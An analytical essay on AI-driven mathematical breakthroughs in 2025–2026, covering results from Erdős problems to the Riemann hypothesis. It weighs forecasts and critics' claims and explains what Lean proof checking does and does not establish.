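Going beyond his own experience, he argued that models are built to produce something that looks like a proof, rather than an actual proof. As an undergraduate, he had typeset his homework to look like a textbook, and he stopped noticing his mistakes. He feared that AI would fool people in the same way, though he made an exception for systems tied to Lean.

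Litt had seen some of this. In September and October 2025 he counted 12 or 13 new papers in algebraic geometry that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense, and the style suggested that language models had written them. In the worst case, he had to read to the middle of the paper before the argument failed.

Hamkins's verdict reports his own experience, so what others achieved can't refute it, but his account of what models are trained to do is easier to dispute. It describes pretraining well, but by then developers were also rewarding models for correct answers and, in cases such as DeepSeekMath-V2, for valid proofs. By August 2026, Aaron Pixton, another research mathematician, was using models "fairly frequently for a variety of things". In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), he warns that their usefulness varies greatly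 with the person and the problem.

### The first new results

The solutions to Erdős problems announced in October 2025 had turned out to be in existing papers, but new solutions soon followed. One of the first was to problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, the student whose Christmas announcement had proved mistaken, gave the problem to GPT-5.2 and to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. A computer could check the result, so nobody had to trust the model. The mathematics was modest, and Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described the problems AI had helped solve by then as minor.

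A test called First Proof was a better guide to everyday research. A group of mathematicians took ten questions from their own current work, mostly lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem). They had solved all ten but kept the proofs unpublished and off the internet until the test was over, according to Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026). They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and gave entrants a week to answer them.

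Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think. It worked autonomously, according to *Research Paper Summaries* (2026), and experts judged six of its solutions correct. They accepted about five of OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine notes that people helped with some entries more than others. AI systems seem to have fully or partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems.

First Proof avoided two weaknesses of FrontierMath, because it graded whole proofs and no company had the answers. But the mathematicians had already done a large part of the research by finding lemmas that were true, useful and provable. Proving such a lemma is work that a supervisor might give to a good graduate student.

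### How a model beat the square grid

The May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was a much more significant result. The conjecture concerns u(n), the largest number of pairs that can be exactly 1 apart among n points on a flat sheet. For four points the answer is 5, which is achieved by two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 that share an edge.

For large n, a square grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n such pairs.

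Shrinking the grid gives more pairs at distance 1. Moving two steps along and one step up covers a distance of √5 steps, because 1² + 2² = 5. There are eight such moves, allowing for direction and for swapping the 1 and the 2. If each step has length 1/√5, all eight moves have length exactly 1, and the number of pairs rises to about 4n. Steps of length 1/√65 give about 8n pairs, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which allows sixteen moves.

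Larger numbers can offer even more moves, but the moves get longer too, so they only fit in a very large grid. In 1946 Erdős worked out what the best choice achieves:

u(n) ≥ n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a positive constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, though extremely slowly, and the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In other words, for any ε above 0, however small, u(n) is less than n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough.

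The disproof shows that for some fixed δ above 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs. Even a tiny δ is enough, because c/log log n eventually falls below it. From then on the new arrangements beat the grid, and by a growing factor.

The model's new step was to replace the square grid with an arrangement of points built using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. The grid already depends on some number theory. For example, 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways because it is 5 × 13, and each of those primes is a sum of two squares.

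OpenAI found the proof while evaluating an unreleased general-purpose model. Humans had posed the problem and also checked the answer. Nine mathematicians, including Litt, Thomas Bloom and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, signed a companion paper on the proof. The argument takes 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Mathlib, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

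MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals* without hesitation. That is the journal in Litt's bet, but the disproof alone doesn't settle the bet. The problem is in geometry, although the solution uses number theory, and a single counterexample to a major conjecture is almost exactly what Litt had said wouldn't count.

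### Counterexamples in July, zeros in August

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps whose outputs are polynomials in the inputs, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks area near each point. For this F it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes F. The conjecture was that, in any number of dimensions, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

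A counterexample may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. A computer can calculate the determinant, and a map that sends two different points to the same output has no inverse. The impressive part was finding the example. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes an assessment that Claude was "highly unlikely" to have found it by brute force. About half a year earlier, Litt had said that a model told to keep looking for interesting examples in algebraic geometry, the field this conjecture belongs to, would fail essentially every time.

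Disproofs of two more conjectures appeared before the end of July. One conjecture was about 30 years old, and the other, attributed to Maxwell, was 153 years old. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Three of them resolved Erdős problems, and another constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object not previously known to exist. Bloom told reporters that "in terms of constructions, this is big", but he rejected talk of replacing mathematicians, because the system had drawn on more than a century of their theory.

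Most of these results are examples that people had failed to find, but the other August result was a general theorem. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved weaker statements, that at least a certain share of them lie there. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that more than one third do, and by 2020 others had raised the figure to 41.6%. In August 2026, work with AI raised it to 67.2%, a gain of 25.6 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the previous half-century.

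This still left the hypothesis open. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line wouldn't have settled it, because the percentage is a limit. There could still be infinitely many exceptions, as long as their share of the zeros tends to zero further up.

### How often the models succeeded

Companies rarely say how many open problems their models failed to solve, but Epoch AI published a more systematic test on 1 September 2026. Bloom picked 68 open Erdős problems that he considered both important and hard. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to write their solutions in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

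With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems. It was surprisingly consistent on some of them, disproving problem 74 in all six attempts at $47 to $271 per attempt. The other 63 problems stayed unsolved, most after two to five attempts.

All these attempts, including the failures, cost a little over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. That is less than half of what Litt's bet allows per paper. The comparison is rough, because mathematicians had not yet judged whether the five solutions were good enough for the *Annals*, and a model that fails on 63 of 68 problems can't be relied on to solve any particular one. But Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the test, so solving two in a single run was a lot.

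### Why Litt changed his mind

In a February 2026 essay prompted by First Proof, Litt wrote of his bet with Besiroglu, "I now expect to lose this bet." Weeks or months earlier, he had put his chance of losing at around 25%.

Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* shows that Litt had slowly been moving his predicted dates forward for a year. In February he changed his view of the models that already existed, concluding that he had misjudged what they could do. He thought the error had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which was mostly cautious. According to Quanta Magazine, he also wrote that "it's very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer".

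He still doubted whether a model could invent an idea as fruitful as the scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry, though he admitted that he might not be able to either. He also wondered whether a model could make an interesting new definition, ask the right question, or carry out an argument that isn't routine for the right expert. He didn't think any part of mathematics was beyond models in principle, but he was still unsure of their ability to find analogies and guiding ideas.

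The unit distance disproof seems to answer the last of those questions, since the right experts had 80 years to work on the problem. The others remain open. *AI in mathematics 2026*, an overview by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid (kubuondr, 2026), reports that by early summer mathematicians were saying AI could carry out research but not choose its direction. The results from May to August hardly test that claim, because people had posed the best-known problems decades before a model solved them.

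## What happened to the hardest open problems in autumn 2026?

In July 2025, Daniel Litt wrote that there was obviously no clear prospect of AI proving the Riemann hypothesis soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters' combined estimate for the date of a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 a week before the proof came out that November.

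Crowd dates like these lag behind opinion because many forecasters enter a number and don't update it. Suppose 60 of 101 forecasters said 2045 in the spring and never changed their answer. The other 41 could all move to 2027 and the median would still be 2045. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A median date also doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gives to the next year or two, so one early proof is weaker evidence against these forecasts than the gap suggests. But the crowd had also underestimated progress on MATH and the Olympiad.

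Specialists were unsure too. The night before the announcement, a dinner companion asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls advising against being sure of such things any more. Claude, which helped find the proof, made a worse forecast. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later wrote that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

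### Navier–Stokes, 8 September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the speed at some point can become infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or blowup. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution to each.

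On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen even when the outside force is smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked for 88 hours and sent each other almost 5 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

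The agents built on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. They had shown how to combine infinitely many smooth layers of flow into a flow with a singularity, but the force needed to drive it was no longer smooth. The remaining step was to find a similar construction with a smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to do this for the Euler equations, the case with ν = 0, and announced it 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result.

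Shortly before this happened, on 3 September, Tao (2026) described a solution generated mainly by AI as "an increasingly realistic scenario" and worried that it might come in a form that taught the field little. Tao also pointed out that the problem has little direct physical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their simulations work.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup with no outside force (f = 0). Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Mathematicians had thought this approach might work.

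### Several hundred results in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, though sources disagree about the number. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't give a total. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results. OpenAI found errors in three manuscripts and withdrew them within a day.

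This method took much less computing than the one used on Navier–Stokes. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

One of the best-known results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about networks in which every point needs a colour, and every link has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once the colour at the other end is known. If all the rules can be obeyed, finding the colours is easy, because choosing a colour for one point determines the rest. The conjecture says that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, no efficient method can even tell a network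 where 99% of the rules can hold from one where only 1% can, if P ≠ NP.

The conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well efficient methods can approximate the best solution to some problems. Suppose the task is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that many specialists had doubted the conjecture was true.

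Aaronson lists a dozen other results from the release, and thinks any of them could have been the result of the year in its area. One showed that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers, a basic operation in computing, from roughly n^2.37 to n^2.25. A third multiplies two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, beating a barrier from the 1960s, though the gain is far too small to be useful. At least one result, on building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most experts expected.

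### Yang–Mills and a limit on quantum computers

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds the nuclei of atoms together. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades, but nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. To solve the Millennium problem, someone must prove this and also prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the first part, for the theory without matter particles. Dan Kagan-Kans, who interviewed physicists about the proof, reported in November that a committee of five outside experts had accepted it. The mass gap was still unproved in late November.

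In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits what quantum computers can do. A quantum computer can sometimes answer a yes-or-no question about a long list of data after reading exponentially fewer entries than an ordinary computer, but the theorem implies that this can't happen on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day.

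### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in every ln x is prime, so adding up 1/ln x for every whole number x from 2 to a million estimates the number of primes in that range. The estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 129. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the difference for primes up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

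Bernhard Riemann connected this difference to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which he extended to complex numbers s where the sum itself doesn't settle on a value. The function is zero at infinitely many points whose real part, β, is between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the difference between the estimate and the true count, and the wave's size grows roughly like n^β. As Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it, the hypothesis is that β is always exactly ½.

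The August result had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros have β = ½, but nobody had been able to rule out others with β arbitrarily close to 1. One of the results of 6 October proved that β always lies between 1/8 and 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the October bound allows the estimate of that number to be wrong by about 10²¹, or 5%, whereas the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹².

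Number theorists were impressed anyway. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version. The proof also connects old concepts in unexpected ways, whereas experts had thought a proof would need new ones.

### From Stepanov to the primes

Alpöge and Claude finished the full proof 41 days after the October release. The proof grew out of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis. In that version, the numbers come from a system with only q elements, like the hours on a clock. An equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 then has a finite number of solutions, N, and the hypothesis is that N differs from q by at most a constant times √q.

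Stepanov's idea was to construct a function that is zero at every solution, and zero many times over. For example, (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1, because its first two derivatives are zero there as well. Suppose the function is zero at least m times over at each of the N solutions, but isn't zero everywhere. Its complexity limits the total number of zeros, counted this way, to some number D. Then

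mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

If m = √q and D = q√q + cq, where c is a constant, this gives N ≤ q + c√q, which is the bound the hypothesis requires in one direction. The method works because m is large.

It's hard to do the same for ordinary primes, because nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, and without derivatives it isn't clear what it would mean to be zero many times over. According to Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes, the new proof gets around this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift acts as one more unit of Stepanov's multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though the multiplicity in a standard version of Stepanov's argument is also about √q.

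The work began when Alpöge recognised a less noticed argument in OpenAI's October release as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. For two weeks Alpöge and Claude tried several ways to restore the multiplicity. On 20 October they settled on a weighted sum over primes. Later they found a construction that behaved like a multiplicity of 2, and then saw that further theta lifts would add more. They had the full result on 16 November.

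The sum they chose measures how far the primes depart from their expected pattern:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.84. For example, G(10) is 1.86.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the finished argument into three stages:

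1. The chains of theta lifts, with a great deal of other number theory, show that certain combinations of these sums can't rise above x^(½ + 9ε), however small ε is. This holds for every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows as far out as anyone likes. Nearly all the difficulty is here.
2. A zero with β greater than ½ would push the sums above that limit somewhere in a late enough window. So there are no such zeros.
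3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, one at β and one at 1 − β. If none has β above ½, none can have β below it, and every zero must be on the line.

The proof also covers the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, which control how primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, for example. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

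On the same day that Alpöge's attempt appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of another attempt, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft was posted a year earlier than planned. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within hours.

### Permanents and exotic spheres

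Three days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It compares two formulas that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both formulas add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Those signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only like a fixed power of n.

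Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the new bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

steps for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n whatever k is, so both bounds are enough. They are still far below 2ⁿ.

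Complexity theorists have long regarded this as a warm-up for P versus NP, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check an answer to a problem can always find one quickly. Most of them believe it can't (P ≠ NP). Aaronson had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP, but lowered that to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture about how long the hardest such problems take to solve. The new proofs raised it to 96%.

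A less famous result from the same day may be better evidence of what ordinary users could do. Three computer scientists found an algorithm that connects all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight, in time proportional to the network's size and without randomness. The problem had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, whereas OpenAI's best-known results that autumn came from internal models.

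Then, in six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as the website GeekRadar reported. The conjecture said that if a smooth four-dimensional space can be continuously stretched and bent into a sphere, it can be turned into one smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible. Mathematicians have known of exotic spheres in seven dimensions since 1956, but no earlier method had settled whether they exist in four.

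### Which predictions these results settle

Litt's remark about the horizon was a fair description of the situation in July 2025. He gave no date, so the proof sixteen months later made it out of date rather than false. The Metaculus forecasts did give dates, and even the last ones were about nine years too late.

Tao's forecast from late 2024, that AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years, is harder to judge. The forecast failed in under two years if finding a proof from a single prompt counts as research, but it remains undecided if research includes choosing the question, because people had posed all of these famous problems too. The claim from early summer that AI can't set the direction of research is undecided for the same reason.

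Litt had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably count towards his bet with Besiroglu, but the October proof of the weaker version might fit the terms better. The bet rules out detailed guidance, but Alpöge worked closely with Claude for weeks. It also requires papers as good as those in the *Annals*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's paper on the conjecture so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Litt has until March 2030 to decide.

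In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis removes a doubt sceptics could still hold until November, that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. His reason was that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a strong argument about how hard a problem AI can solve, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds. In Epoch AI's September test, 63 of the 68 chosen Erdős problems stayed unsolved.

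Predictions about reliability are therefore mostly unaffected. McCoy and colleagues expected models to be worse at unfamiliar tasks than at equally hard familiar ones, and Sato found mistakes on short rows of brackets. A model could prove any of these theorems and still have both faults. The proofs also don't affect LeCun's objection that token-by-token prediction fails in the physical world, since even the Navier–Stokes result is about an idealised fluid with no molecules.

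Litt doubted whether a model could invent a really fruitful concept, and that question is also still open. The October result on the zeta function combined existing ideas, but Moshkovitz described the central construction in the Unique Games proof as completely new and "alien". It will probably take years to find out whether anyone else can use that construction.

After the Riemann proof, one prediction market's implied probability that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, but thinks 5% was too low.

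## Do tools and proof checkers rescue the critics' claim?

Many of the best-known results of autumn 2026 came with Lean code, so critics of language models can argue that the successes belong to hybrids that combine a neural network with symbolic software. Symbolic software follows explicit rules, as calculators and proof checkers do. The old claim that a language model can't do serious mathematics by itself might then still stand.

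Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids, known as neurosymbolic systems, for many years. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), he expected the approach behind ChatGPT to "soon flame out". Two days after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stressed Alpöge's own part in the work and pointed out that the proof relied heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that hundreds of people or more built over several years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing like this. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by methods that were of little use for anything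 else.

In the post, Marcus mainly asks whether the success will spread to other fields, and he doesn't claim that language models alone can't do mathematics. He also mentions his 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. That seems right so far, at least compared with the open-ended fields in the post. But the prediction is hard to reconcile with the expectation that mathematics would be a lasting weakness of AI, because it implies that mathematics should be one of the things AI does best.

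The word "hybrid" is also used broadly. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the approach a "broad church", and *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* includes two commercial chatbot models in it. If any model that can run a few lines of Python counts, nearly every AI product is a hybrid. Whether the critics' defence holds therefore depends on what the symbolic software did in each case.

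### Four uses of symbolic software

- A model can use a calculator or run code while it solves a problem. GPT-4, for example, did better on MATH when it could run code.
- A system can use Lean during its search for a proof, checking each step as it goes and dropping the ones that Lean rejects.
- Developers can use Lean to decide which attempts to reward during training. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is an example in which Lean judges the individual steps as well as the complete proof. A model trained with Lean might later write proofs in ordinary English without it.
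- Someone can translate a finished proof into Lean to find out whether it's correct.

Code and Lean-guided search directly help a model solve a problem, so they matter most for the claim about language models alone. Checking a finished proof, like grading an Olympiad solution, adds nothing to the proof's argument.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

The critics' defence works best for AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. Google DeepMind (2024) announced both systems in July 2024. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the full method behind AlphaProof.

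AlphaProof needed more practice problems than people could feasibly write in Lean by hand. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to train on. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

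A neural network then worked on these statements one step at a time. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 up. The network might try induction, and Lean would then list two smaller tasks: show that 0² + 0 is even, and show that if n² + n is even, so is (n + 1)² + (n + 1). For the second task, the network might rewrite the expression as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1), a sum of two even numbers. Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules. The network trained on each successful proof, so it gradually became able to prove harder statements. DeepMind had used a similar method in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

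For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also used test-time reinforcement learning. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more specific versions, and trained on those and the original instead of the 80 million general statements.

AlphaGeometry 2 divided the work differently. A symbolic program used fixed rules of geometry to derive everything it could from the given facts. When it got stuck, a language model suggested adding something to the diagram, and the symbolic program tried again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side. A line from the midpoint to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, from which the program can derive that the angles are equal.

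At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including problem 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. Luong and Lockhart acknowledged that people had to translate the problems for the systems, and that the systems took two to three days, compared with nine hours for the students.

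AlphaProof could not have existed without Lean, which provided the rewards in training and checked every step. So anyone who believed in 2024 that a language model alone couldn't win an Olympiad medal had no reason to change their mind because of AlphaProof's result.

At the 2025 Olympiad, AI systems attempted the same six problems with and without the proof checker Lean. Scientific American noted that some entrants submitted Lean proofs, including the company Harmonic, which posted formal proofs of five problems. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, combines a model trained for proof search with a tree search and a component that reasons informally, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). OpenAI's and Google's models also solved five problems but wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so Lean wasn't necessary for a gold-medal score.

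Lean-based systems have remained very strong at competitions. On the 2025 Putnam, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. But DeepSeekMath-V2 had earned nearly full marks on the 2024 Putnam with proofs in ordinary language.

### Which successes depended on the software?

The table sorts some of the main results by how they used symbolic software. "Unclear" means the public accounts don't settle the question.

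| Result | Calculator or code | Lean in the search | Lean in training | Lean check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH, 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| AlphaProof's Olympiad problems, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Part of the search |
| OpenAI's Olympiad gold, 2025 | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Google's Olympiad gold, 2025 | None reported | No | Unclear | No |
| Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 Olympiad | No | No | Unclear | No |
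| Unit distance disproof, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes blowup, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

The training column contains the most gaps. OpenAI gave almost no details about how it trained its 2025 model. Luong and Lockhart mention "theorem-proving data" and new reinforcement learning techniques, but not whether any of that data was in Lean. A critic could suspect that these models' skill comes partly from training with a proof checker. Even if it does, the finished models wrote their Olympiad proofs without one.

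It's hard to tell how much Lean contributed to finding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus calls Lean a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", which makes it sound like the source of the solution. Lean can complete routine steps, but someone has to supply the argument, and the chains of theta lifts central to this proof came from Alpöge and Claude. Lean may also have caught mistakes. It was certainly essential to the proof's acceptance, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and nobody could have checked them in a day.

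A checker can also help a system that makes many attempts. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 100 independent tries. The probability of at least one success in 300 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Without a checker, the correct proof would be mixed in with about 300 wrong ones, and the model might not be able to identify it. Lean can do so automatically, which makes the combined system far more reliable than the model alone. That difference supports critics who say that language models are unreliable, but not those who say that the models can't find such proofs, because the model wrote the correct one.

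Two sets of results suggest that the network matters more than the checker. In Epoch AI's September test on 68 open Erdős problems, all five models had to write their solutions in Lean, but only GPT-6 Astra solved any. Xena reports that only about 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. The roughly 400 without it include the three that OpenAI withdrew. Others may also turn out to be wrong, and OpenAI may have checked them in other ways, but the correct ones didn't depend on a published Lean proof.

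### What a Lean certificate establishes

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has to hold up down to the foundations of mathematics. But a formal proof establishes only the exact statement in the code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, posed the four questions that the Lean and Mathlib communities answered for the Riemann hypothesis.

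Buzzard first asks whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in ordinary language. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. It's much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit into no family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the theorem has a proof, since a mistake in the list would probably make it false.

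For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code left out the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to settle a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume it did.

Reviewers must also check that the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file.

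Code that compiles might still prove something other than what it appears to. For example, a file could redefine the zeta function to equal 1 everywhere. The function would then have no zeros, so the claim that all its important zeros lie on one line would be trivially true. Lean's *Comparator* guards against this by comparing the theorem in the code with a trusted statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

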